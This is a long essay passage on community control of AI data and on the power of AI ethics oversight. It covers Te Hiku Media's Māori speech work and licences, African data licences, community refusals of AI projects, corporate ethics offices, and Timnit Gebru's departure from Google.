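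A government could likewise defend an AI system by dismissing foreign criticism of it as colonial, but this is harder when the critics are its own citizens. Png gives the example of the Nubian Rights Forum, which went to court to challenge Kenya's plan for a national database of identity and biometric records. Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers who served in Britain's colonial army, and officials had long made it difficult for them to get identity cards. In 2020 the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and location data for the system, and told it to adopt proper regulations before going ahead.

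Campaigners in Buenos Aires challenged a face recognition system that the city was allowed to use only to find fugitives. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, court-appointed experts found in 2022 that the authorities had used it to look up more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

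## Community control of data

A community that holds the data an AI developer needs can set conditions, decline to share the data, or build the system itself. Indigenous groups call this data sovereignty, a people's right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about or from them. The best-known example in AI is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand.

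### Three hundred hours in ten days

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five tribes, or iwi. New Zealand's government had suppressed the Māori language, te reo Māori, for decades, and only about 71,000 people now speak it fluently. The station recorded elders talking about their lives so that listeners could hear how native speakers sounded.

In 2013 the elders agreed to put the archive online. According to Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), 84 per cent of the tribes' members lived outside the region. But the large platforms' terms would have given their owners rights over the recordings, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

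Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to teach computers to do it. Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with text, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days. They read over 200,000 phrases and supplied more than 300 hours of labelled speech, under a licence that let Te Hiku use it only for the benefit of Māori.

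Companies also wanted Māori speech data, but Te Hiku declined to hand over its recordings and accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own tools, including Kaituhi, which transcribes speech, and Rongo, an app that helps people with pronunciation.

### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. *Kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, includes duties to ancestors and descendants, so a guardian isn't free to sell whatever it holds. Te Hiku has written several versions of a kaitiakitanga licence, for its data and for each of its tools. Their main clauses are:

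| Clause | What it means in practice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku remains guardian of its data and tools | Someone who gains access does not gain ownership | How contributors could overrule Te Hiku |
| Use must follow *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols | A lawful use can still breach the licence | What custom requires when Māori disagree |
| Benefits return to the source of the data | Te Hiku reinvests them in its language work | How much is due, and to whom |
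| Users may not build Māori datasets or language models with the transcription tool | A company can't use the transcripts to train a rival system | How Te Hiku would find out |
| Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian | The uploader decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its software | Whether relatives of the person recorded have a say |
| Te Hiku may revise the licence | It can respond to new technology | Whether contributors must agree to the change |

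Programmers who want to connect their own software to Te Hiku's speech tools must sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, for tracking or for mining Māori data, according to Kukutai (2024) in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. The signed agreement gives Te Hiku a contract it can enforce against a named person or company.

The pronunciation app is also designed to protect its users. It processes speech on the phone, and Te Hiku Media receives a recording only if the user chooses to share it. Under the app's licence, Te Hiku then becomes guardian of the recording and the software's scores for it. It may use both to improve its models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation. The licence sets out no procedure for users who later change their minds.

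Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* describes guardianship, but a court would probably treat Te Hiku as an ordinary copyright holder or party to a contract. The licence acknowledges this mismatch and presents itself as an attempt to keep Indigenous authority over data while working within "a Western construct".

### Who decides when the software is ready

Te Hiku also decides what its software is for. Its language experts can stop a release, whereas participants in most AI projects can report errors and hope that the developers fix them.

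*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which experts refused to approve a new version of a Māori transcription model. The new version made fewer errors overall and fixed much of an earlier problem, in which the model lost text whenever a second person started speaking. But many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version sometimes transcribed their *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the fault, and they corrected it with about 90 more hours of speech from volunteers and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English.

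As the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, the word error rate (words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken) fell from 27 to 10 per cent. In a blog post for NVIDIA, which makes the chips Te Hiku uses, Lee reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Scoop (2024) describes the 92 per cent as the best in the world.

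Outsiders can't easily check how well Te Hiku's models perform, because Te Hiku measures them on its own private test. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) explains that it keeps the test private to protect the language community's sovereignty, though it does work with others on Māori speech recognition. People would rightly be suspicious of a company that kept its benchmark secret, and the same standard should apply to Te Hiku. It could let a trusted university run the test without publishing the recordings.

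Te Hiku had good reasons to write its own test. FLEURS, a widely used public test in many languages, has only four Māori speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judged that two of them pronounced the language poorly. Its sentences came from Wikipedia articles translated from English. In one, the translator used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including four born before 1930 who grew up with little English at home.

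As Te Hiku's model got better at understanding these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. They may be right, but learners with poor pronunciation also use speech recognition. The model also lost a little accuracy on younger native speakers and on bilingual speech, which Te Hiku accepted because the community's priority was to restore the older sound. OpenAI or Google would probably have chosen differently, since most of their potential users are younger.

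About 20 Māori radio stations use Te Hiku's platform, and the Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound has worked with Te Hiku on transcription, according to the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024). Speech researchers at the same university wrote of community-led development in *Hey, Siri* (2022) that "we do not yet know if it will work", but it has worked for transcribing Māori.

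### When Whisper learned Māori

OpenAI released Whisper, a free model for speech recognition, in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI used 680,000 hours of online audio to train it, of which 1,381 hours were in Māori. That is more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their ten days. The true amount may be smaller, because OpenAI identified languages automatically and found that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English.

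Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded for Te Hiku in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison's 2023 link post of the same title). These questions apply whether or not OpenAI copied any of Te Hiku's own recordings. According to a summary by Best of AI, Te Hiku also adapted Whisper to Māori and New Zealand English as an experiment. The error rate fell considerably, but Te Hiku said it would not deploy such a model.

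In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed consulting Māori about their data and then retraining Whisper without it. Retraining would not have removed the original from the computers of people who had already downloaded it, and the new version might also have been worse for Māori speakers who had no objection to Whisper. Meanwhile, other developers were free to build on the original. One made *Whisper Small Maori* by further training a small version of Whisper on FLEURS, the test that Te Hiku considers full of mistakes. The resulting model still got about 30 per cent of the words wrong on that data.

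### FAIR and CARE

Te Hiku's dispute with OpenAI reflects a wider disagreement about what makes data well managed. In 2016 a group of scientists, publishers and funders proposed the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers, published the CARE principles in 2019 because it thought FAIR ignored differences in power and the history of how researchers had acquired Indigenous data. The letters stand for:

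- **Collective benefit.** The people the data comes from should gain from it as a group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Māori tribes used a platform called Te Whata to see local vaccination rates and decide where to send their own health workers.
- **Authority to control.** Indigenous peoples should govern data about them, including data that a government or university already holds.
- **Responsibility.** Those who use the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, for instance by training its members to do the analysis themselves.
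- **Ethics.** Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the life of the data, and they should help judge what counts as harm.

The FAIR principles mostly concern the condition of data, while CARE concerns people and purposes. A collection of funeral chants with a catalogue number, a standard file format and a clear licence could be fully FAIR even if the person who recorded them never asked the mourners. Under CARE, a researcher would need the authority of the people the chants belong to.

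The two sets of principles are compatible, and the alliance wants researchers to follow both. FAIR doesn't require data to be open to everyone, since "accessible" can mean that anyone may apply for access. A library could list the chants publicly and let the family or tribe decide who hears them.

Like most principles in AI ethics, CARE is voluntary. In New Zealand it has some support in the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. Many Māori now count data among these. But Kukutai points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights.

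### Two licences for African languages

African researchers face a problem much like Te Hiku's, but often have less freedom to choose their terms. The legal scholar Chijioke Okorie says that funders of African language data usually require researchers to release it into the public domain. Okorie, Melissa Omino and colleagues wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) as an alternative. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) analyses the licence. The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners then drew on NOODL for their Esethu licence, set out in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025).

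| | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the data without paying | Anyone in a country that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Researchers and other non-commercial users anywhere, and African businesses |
| Who owes something | Users in high-income countries | Commercial users from outside Africa |
| What they owe | A benefit chosen by the dataset's provider, such as money, access to computers or training | A licence fee |
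| Where it goes | To the provider or community, as they arrange | Into new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages |
| Who must act on a breach | The provider | The organisations behind the dataset |

NOODL started from the idea that giving every user the same terms favours whoever has the most computers. The people who helped create its first dataset, recordings of Kenya's Dholuo language, chose the licence in workshops. It requires users in rich countries to contact the provider before using the data, so the community at least learns who they are.

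Both licences have odd rules about who is exempt. In April 2026 Tarkowski pointed out that NOODL's obligations did not apply to China, home to some of the largest AI companies. A doctoral student in Portugal would therefore owe a benefit for data that Tencent could use without owing anything. Lelapa's researchers argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world instead, but had trouble defining an African business. They settled on a business registered and headquartered in Africa, or one abroad whose largest shareholding is African. Naspers, a Cape Town company that is among the world's biggest technology investors, would seem to meet that definition and so pay nothing.

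It is also unclear how much money will return to the speakers. The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read aloud by eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand it to 893 hours within a year. But they assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of the original cost and grows by 20 per cent each quarter, which adds up to about 16 per cent over the year. At the same price per hour, that would pay for fewer than two more hours.

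With only ten hours of speech, Rajab and colleagues improved a speech model from Meta. They trained it further on part of the data and tested it on the rest, and its word error rate fell from 35.6 to 31 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the gain for isiXhosa speakers in general is uncertain.

NOODL has spread a little beyond Dholuo. Two datasets released under it are the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Mada Narratives* (2026), which offers 17 transcribed stories from Cameroon, and Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), which offers clips from Ugandan radio stations. The institute adds a rule limiting its stories to research, although NOODL has no general ban on commercial use. The institute's *FUB-Narratives* (2025), a Fulfulde collection, also forbids redistribution. A user who reads only the standard licence could therefore break these added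 rules unknowingly.

### Where control breaks down

A licence binds people who get the data from its guardian, but it does little to stop a company from collecting similar material elsewhere, as OpenAI apparently did with Māori. Te Hiku could keep its archive off YouTube, but it couldn't remove every Māori speech, song and lesson that other people had put there. The law may even allow a company to copy such material. Since 2021, Singapore has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, and contracts cannot override that right.

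Communities often don't hold the rights to material documenting their heritage. According to *TK Licenses*, Local Contexts began designing licences for Indigenous heritage in 2008, but found that its partner communities were mostly worried about material whose copyright they did not own. Whoever made a recording usually had the better legal claim. Local Contexts turned to labels that state what a community expects of users. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached these labels to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that the labels have no legal force, though they help librarians who want to do the right thing.

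A community with a sound legal claim still has to discover the breach and pay for a lawyer. Companies seldom publish a full list of their training data, so the Dholuo speakers might never learn that a model had used their recordings. If they did, they would probably have to sue a foreign company with far more money, perhaps in a foreign court. Tarkowski treats enforcement of NOODL as an open question and thinks that outreach may partly address it. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the licence, commissioned the report in which he raises these doubts. A legal fund shared by many small language communities would help more than adding another clause to the licence.

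A community that builds its own system instead of licensing its data needs computers. Te Hiku trained its models on eight NVIDIA A100 chips, in a building that its chief technology officer called derelict. It relied on public grants, which the government can stop awarding. MBIE's *Leveraging te reo Māori natural language processing for collaborative climate change action* lists one of these grants at NZ$999,999 over two years.

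The cost of some tools is falling. Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, and the software can run offline on an ordinary computer. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. A chatbot is much harder to build. According to a University of Waikato report, large language models need a great deal of text, which a small population of speakers has not produced. A Māori organisation would probably have to adapt a model trained by somebody else, including on whatever Māori text its makers had collected.

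### Who speaks for a language?

Even a data guardian with money and good lawyers has to show that it has the right to act for others. Te Hiku is accountable to five northern tribes, but many Māori belong to other tribes. Duncan and colleagues also acknowledge that its test favours northern speech.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on data ethics, praises Te Hiku's work but argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that it had a conflict of interest when it attacked Lionbridge, because the two were competing to digitise the language. He says that te reo belongs to no single person or tribe, and that the campaign to save it has always aimed to get everyone using it. He opens the post by calling automated Māori speech recognition colonisation, whoever builds it, but later writes that no one can colonise te reo. The New Straits Times' *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty indigenous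 peoples* (2023) quotes him as saying, "Data is like our land and natural resources". His slides for *AI and data governance* (2025) again stated that the language "can't be stolen or colonised".

Distinguishing the language from recordings of it makes these positions easier to reconcile. Nobody needs permission to learn Māori, but there is a stronger case for requiring permission to use a recording of an elder telling her family's history. Te Hiku's licence is more convincing as protection for such recordings than as a claim over Māori speech in general.

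Other Māori bodies also speak on data. A group working for tribal leaders published its own framework for AI in October 2025, and its lead technician said that data sovereignty was "really not about restriction" (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). The New Zealand government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* warns officials that Māori representatives hold diverse views on its use of generative AI. A company seeking permission could go to whichever body is most likely to give it. Tribes can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who decides about which recordings, just as they may already have rules about who can tell certain stories.

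The problem is larger for isiXhosa, which has about eight million native speakers. Rajab and colleagues intend the community to keep ownership, but the published extracts from their commercial agreement mention only two parties, apparently the organisations that made the dataset. The agreement reserves the proceeds for new language data, which limits elite capture, but it doesn't give speakers a vote on which companies may buy a licence.

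### Do restrictions hold back neglected languages?

Anyone can use open data such as Masakhane's benchmarks immediately, but people who want guarded data have to ask for it. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media warns that its small team can't answer every request and says it puts Indigenous communities and their supporters first. This is a fair way to ration its time, but some useful projects will be delayed or never start.

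Custom licences can also make it hard to combine datasets. Both the Esethu research licence and NOODL require people who adapt the data to share the result on the same terms, so someone who merged isiXhosa and Dholuo recordings into one dataset might be unable to satisfy both. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines such conflicts among African language corpora and offers a checklist for researchers to use before annotating. Unclear terms also cause problems. Gordon and Madekufamba, in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, analysed 249 projects and found that most datasets lacked clear copyright and licensing information.

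Companies may produce something useful without anyone's permission. In his 2025 slides, Taiuru describes generative AI as very good at te reo, but adds that it has its own dialect and that its fluency creates fears as well as opportunities. Tarkowski observes that commercial products reach African users much faster than local ones. This helps someone who needs a transcript today, even if it makes it harder for a local company to survive.

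But lifting restrictions doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work. In 2017 a campaign with Google invited New Zealanders to help correct how Google Maps pronounced Māori place names. Te Ao Māori News' *Google fails to deliver campaign promise to fix Maori pronunciation* (2022) reported that Google had still not fixed the pronunciations. Someone involved in the project had assumed that Google would develop a Māori voice platform, but it never did. Google could have afforded to record and pay Māori speakers on a larger scale than Te Hiku could ever afford.

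Restrictions can also increase the amount of data people share, because some people will not release data without them. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations, but did not release them because no existing licence would have ensured that the people who made them benefited. Te Hiku likewise credits its success in gathering recordings partly to the trust it had built as a guardian. Nobody has compared similar languages with open and restricted data to see which gained better tools, so the overall effect on the speed of development is unknown.

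These projects still depend on openness, as its defenders can point out. Te Hiku built its models with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and the Esethu team needed Meta's freely available speech model to test its data. Both would have progressed more slowly if those organisations had demanded a benefit in return. But NVIDIA's free software runs on the chips it sells, whereas a tribe that gives away recordings of its elders has no comparable product to sell.

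## The right to refuse and tests for empty reform

A community can keep a company from using its data, as Te Hiku did, but the company may build much the same system from other material. To prevent that, the community would need a say in whether anyone builds the system at all. Participatory projects rarely offer this, and none of the 80 that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI.

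In an appendix to their paper, Birhane and colleagues sort participatory projects by purpose. In some, people help improve a dataset or a model through small tasks with fixed roles. In others, people advise on a design. This can benefit both sides, but the company has already decided what the product is for, and nobody can question whether it should exist. In a third type, which they call collective exploration, a community starts from its own needs and can drop the tool if it conflicts with them. Birhane and colleagues say this is rare in AI because it takes a long time and the field rewards efficiency, accuracy and new records.

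The option to refuse matters even to people who would never use it. If a hospital needs its patients' agreement before it installs diagnostic software, the patients can demand that a doctor review every result. Otherwise they can only suggest it, and the hospital can ignore them.

A veto can also do harm, which critics discuss less often. A deaf patient may badly want the transcription software that her neighbours vote against. Refusing can also hurt the person who refuses. In her essay for 4S, Eirliani Abdul Rahman, who resigned from Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, describes refusal as more than a flat "no", because it can draw attention to values that developers have ignored. But she also cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's point that not everyone is in a position to refuse. One of her proposals is to set up advisory councils of Indigenous and other marginalised people, which is surprising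 because she had just seen how easily a company can dissolve an advisory council.

### Who would decide?

Rachel Adams asked her readers to imagine a future without AI because she wanted to raise a question that people in the field rarely ask. She did not say who should choose such a future, and nobody needs authority to raise the question. A welfare ministry that tried to describe how it would manage without a scoring system might find that it never needed one, but nothing obliges it to try. Adams does not reject every use of AI, and she values African researchers' work on software for their own languages.

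The Decolonial AI Manyfesto goes further and calls for community-based governance of AI. It doesn't define the community or say how the community would make decisions, and this is partly deliberate. Raziye Buse Çetin, a member of the team behind it, explained in Radical AI's *What is Decolonial AI?* that they wanted to start many conversations and include contradictory views. She said that refusing certain AI systems "should always be there and possible". She also wondered how much of AI would be left after decolonisation.

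People can sign the Manyfesto and organise workshops around it, but a signature gives them no authority over a company. The text rejects kinds of inclusivity that "do not destabilize current patterns of domination", but a company can ignore that sentence as easily as it can ignore an advisory panel. Çetin acknowledged another limit when she said that she could not have held the same conversation in Turkish, her first language, and did not know how to translate "decolonial".

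Sabelo Mhlambi, who also helped draft the text, told Stanford HAI of a more drastic possibility, that African countries might cut off large foreign corporations and build their own systems. Governments have the legal authority to do this, but Mhlambi raised it only as an extreme case, and the continent has not tried it. Citizens might be wary of such a move, as a smaller example from Uganda suggests. In January 2021 President Yoweri Museveni blocked Facebook two days before an election, after the company had removed accounts linked to his government. He complained of the arrogance of outsiders who decided who was good and who was bad, but the block also deprived his opponents of a place to campaign.

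Dan McQuillan, who teaches computing at Goldsmiths in London, would give the decision to the people most affected. His *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* calls for workers' and people's councils to act as a brake on AI. Members would draw on what they know about how work gets done, including the informal cooperation that managers don't see, and ask how a proposed system would affect it. His talk *Towards an antifascist AI* instead has the councils put marginalised people's perspectives at the core of AI practice. That role makes them participants in building AI, but to act as a brake they would also need the power to stop it.

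McQuillan doesn't explain what would oblige a company to obey his councils. They would assert their right to a view without waiting for anyone to grant it, so they would depend on strikes, publicity or sympathetic officials. He names no council that has stopped an AI system. His inspirations are workers at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, who drew up a plan in the 1970s to make kidney dialysis machines and wind turbines instead of weapons, and workers who occupied the GKN factory in Florence when a hedge fund wanted to close it. The Lucas plan was detailed and practical, but management rejected it and later dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the engineers behind it.

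His case for refusal also rests on the very broad claim that AI produces "fake text and fake knowledge" even when it seems to be right. This is hard to accept, because a correct transcript of an elder's story is as good as one typed by hand. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) is equally sweeping and calls AI "irredeemably harmful". Anyone who believes this has no need of a council, because there is nothing left to deliberate about. People would have more reason to trust a council that could also approve uses of AI.

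### Refusals that worked

Some communities and workforces have stopped or changed a system without any of these institutions.

In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of about 700 flats in Brooklyn, applied to replace the tenants' electronic keys with face recognition. The tenants, most of whom were Black, objected that the technology made more mistakes about people like them and would let the landlord track when they came and went. Because the flats were rent-stabilised, the landlord needed permission from a state housing agency, and more than 130 tenants filed objections with the agency. In November 2019 the landlord dropped the plan, but the cameras already in the buildings stayed.

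Google's employees used a different kind of leverage in 2018, when thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles. The employees changed their own company's conduct for several years, but they could not control its competitors or its later managers.

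In Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, Chile, residents campaigned against a Google data centre that would have used large amounts of groundwater during a long drought. An environmental court partly reversed the permit in February 2024. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design. The residents' campaign changed the part of the project that threatened their water, without ending the project itself.

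These people could cause the company a delay or loss that it had not agreed to risk. A regulator had to hear the tenants, a court could revoke the permit in Cerrillos, and Google's engineers could easily find other jobs. Data workers in Nairobi can rarely find other work so easily, and some say they lost their jobs for organising.

### Does an ethics office have power?

A company could also give its own staff the authority to stop a product. Many companies say they have an office that keeps their AI ethical. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to judge such claims based only on a company's conduct, since outsiders can't observe its managers' motives.

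Biddle and colleagues then ask whether the office has power, meaning that it can get other departments to do things they otherwise would not. They borrow David Hickson and four colleagues' 1971 theory. Under this theory, a department has power if it deals with an uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organisation, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if its work is central, so that the organisation would soon be in trouble without it. A bank's compliance department usually meets these conditions, because the bank could lose its licence if the department stopped working.

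The advisory council that Google set up and dissolved in 2019 had nothing close to a right to refuse. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. Google could close the council after nine days without delaying any product.

Most AI companies could likewise keep operating without their ethicists. Biddle and colleagues think a company comes to need its ethics office only if someone else makes unethical conduct expensive. That might be customers, campaigners, a regulator, or people the company needs, such as a major investor or its best engineers. An ethics office therefore depends on pressure it doesn't control, and may lose its power when a new government stops enforcing the rules.

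Judging an office's centrality by the immediate disruption its removal would cause could make the office that did the most good look like the easiest one to remove. If a company closes an ethics office that regularly blocks dangerous products, products will come out faster, and the harm may take years to affect the company. Under the theory, any power above zero also counts, so an office that altered one product in ten years would not be "merely symbolic".

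Biddle and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a company can have a powerful ethics office and still be ethics-washing. The office may be too small to check most of what the company does. Managers may skip its review whenever a deadline is close. Or wrongdoers may take it over, so that it ensures research subjects give consent while helping to cover up misconduct elsewhere.

Their paper includes a long list of questions for journalists, auditors and regulators. The most revealing are whether the office may refuse a project and has ever done so, whether other departments obey it, whether it has the budget to oversee the company's AI work, whether the company can fire the office's members and on what grounds, and whether former employees are free to criticise the company. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer such questions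 in good faith. If it won't, that is a reason to suspect ethics-washing, though not proof. This seems fair, but it favours companies with good press officers, and a list of rejected projects would be much stronger evidence than a thoughtful interview.

### Questions for a participatory project

Birhane and colleagues wrote 17 questions for teams that plan to involve a community. Several ask about the atmosphere of a project, such as how the team will build trust and whether it will talk openly with participants. Others concern control, and an outsider could check the answers:

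| Question | An answer that suggests shared power | An answer that suggests a facade |
|---|---|---|
| Can participants question whether the product should exist? | A vote against it ends the project | They can suggest features |
| What do participants own, and how do they benefit? | A share of the income or a licence over the data | A gift voucher |
| Can they refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their community? | The clinic treats everyone, whether or not they take part | People who decline wait longer for treatment |
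| Can they change decisions that the team made earlier? | The team has kept money to collect the data again | The model is finished |
| How will the team deal with unequal power among participants? | Tenants meet without the landlord's representative | Whoever speaks the best English speaks for everyone |

The questions are meant for self-examination, and Birhane and colleagues say they are not an exhaustive checklist. A team can therefore answer all 17 in private and judge its own answers. The questions would work better if funders required teams to publish their answers before a project starts and again when it ends.

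The wording also offers only a chance to question a product's existence, which is weaker than the power to prevent it. A participant who withdraws removes only herself from the project, and the company may still use the finished system on her. Birhane and colleagues mention a study of older people who declined to take part in a trial of technology meant to relieve loneliness. Their refusal was effective because the technology could work for them only if they chose to use it, whereas nobody can opt out of a face recognition camera in the same way.

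### Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who with Joy Buolamwini had exposed errors in commercial face software, later led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. They warned that the models absorb prejudice from text on the web, and that the people they harm are often not the people who benefit. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer environmental damage from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

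In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper, and said that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to colleagues that they should stop producing documents about diversity, because the documents made no difference. On 2 December Google told her that her employment was over.

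Gebru says Google fired her. She says she had not resigned and had expected to discuss her departure after a holiday. Google says she offered to resign and that it accepted, making her departure immediate because of a message she had sent to colleagues. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the team had shared the paper for review a day before submitting it, although the rules required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google routinely approved papers at short notice.

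The dispute over whether Gebru resigned matters more to her reputation and Google's than to the test that Biddle and colleagues propose. On either account, managers could order the company's ethics researchers to withdraw findings about a technology it depended on, and the researchers had nobody independent to appeal to. Google also judged that it could do without one of the team's two leaders immediately. By Birhane's standard, Gebru could refuse the order, but not without harm to herself.

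The team did have some influence, however. Mitchell, Gebru and others had invented model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Google and many other companies adopted them. The researchers could improve how Google described its products, but they met resistance when they questioned whether it should keep making its models bigger.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, and the company later changed some of its procedures for dismissing staff and reviewing research. In February 2021 it fired Mitchell, who had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Samy Bengio, who managed both Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that spring.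 Gebru founded an independent research institute. Alex Hanna, who had criticised how fairness researchers treat race, left Google to join it in 2022.

Google put a senior engineer, Marian Croak, in charge of its work on responsible AI and said it would double the number of researchers to about 200. An outsider can't tell from this whether the company had reformed. A larger team can check more products but may have no more power to delay a product. Better evidence would be that one of the researchers had since published a finding their managers disliked and still worked there.

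### "Ethics bashing"

Some critics conclude from cases like this that AI ethics is worthless. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, write that ethics in the hands of large technology companies "does worse than nothing", because it usually allows business as usual and takes money and expertise from better work. They extend the charge to universities, where former critics now earn a living by training professional AI ethicists, which they think serves the companies those critics used to attack. They acknowledge that their own project began with a grant of A$9,000, and that they had noticed AI ethics was easy to get funded.

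Elettra Bietti's warning against "ethics bashing" answers this sort of conclusion, though she wrote it before Gebru left Google. She agrees that companies misuse ethics, but she thinks many critics have accepted the companies' own picture of it as boards, principles and public relations. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of asking what we should do and why. It does not favour self-regulation, and it can just as well be used to argue that a company needs stricter laws or that a product should not exist. She also denies that people must choose between philosophy and political organising.

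Critics need ethics in Bietti's sense. Someone who says $1.32 an hour is too little for reading descriptions of child abuse is making a moral argument, and so is a tenant who says a landlord has no right to scan her face. If moral language were only a cover for power, the critics' arguments would be no better than the companies'.

Bietti's defence of moral inquiry is less helpful to an ethicist who works at Google, because such inquiry may be valuable in itself and still have no effect on what an employer sells. She shows that critics should not dismiss the inquiry, but determining whether an employer listens to it requires evidence about that employer.

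### What would count against the charge?

A more serious problem for the critics is that some versions of the charge fit any outcome equally well, and so give no reason to expect one outcome over another. When Google ended Gebru's employment, critics said that its commitment to ethics had been a facade. If Google had let her publish, a critic could have said that it was tolerating a little dissent to gain credibility. Critics can likewise call a company arrogant if it consults nobody and accuse it of co-opting its opponents if it consults them.

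Defenders of the theory can reply that co-optation is slow, and that a real improvement today may still help preserve an unjust industry. This is possible. Mollema warns only that reformist causes could absorb decolonial demands, which can be true even if many reforms are sound. But a critic who makes the stronger claim should say in advance what the industry would look like if that claim were false, and how long to wait before checking.

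A company accused of ethics-washing would have good evidence against the charge if its ethics office had stopped a product that the company expected to make money from. The evidence would be stronger if the decision came before any scandal and the company did not quietly release the product a year later. If the company had a participation programme, good evidence would be a project it abandoned because participants voted against it, or a contract that gave them part of the income. A company accused of exploiting data workers could point to higher pay, better sick leave or a union it had recognised. The number of ethicists a company employs would be weak evidence, and the number of times its principles mention justice would be weaker still.

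Researchers could also test Phan and colleagues' concern about money by comparing what company-funded and independent teams conclude about the same products. Medical researchers have done this with drug trials and found that trials paid for by a manufacturer tend to favour its drug. If AI research showed no such pattern, that would count against the idea that funding has captured the field, although companies might still influence which questions researchers study.

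Ethics offices may be more effective than they appear, because outsiders see a skewed sample of cases. A dismissal makes the news, while a product that an ethics office stopped early usually stays secret. Companies could correct this by publishing a yearly list of the projects they changed or rejected on ethical grounds, with commercial details removed. Until they do, they have little reason to object when critics judge them by the public cases.

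The protest over Gebru's departure from Google is a small piece of evidence against the broadest claim, that the language of ethics makes people demand less. So many people were outraged partly because Google had presented itself as a leader in responsible AI and had hired her, a well-known critic, to prove it. But most of them wanted an explanation and protection for researchers, and few asked for a change in who owns or controls the technology.
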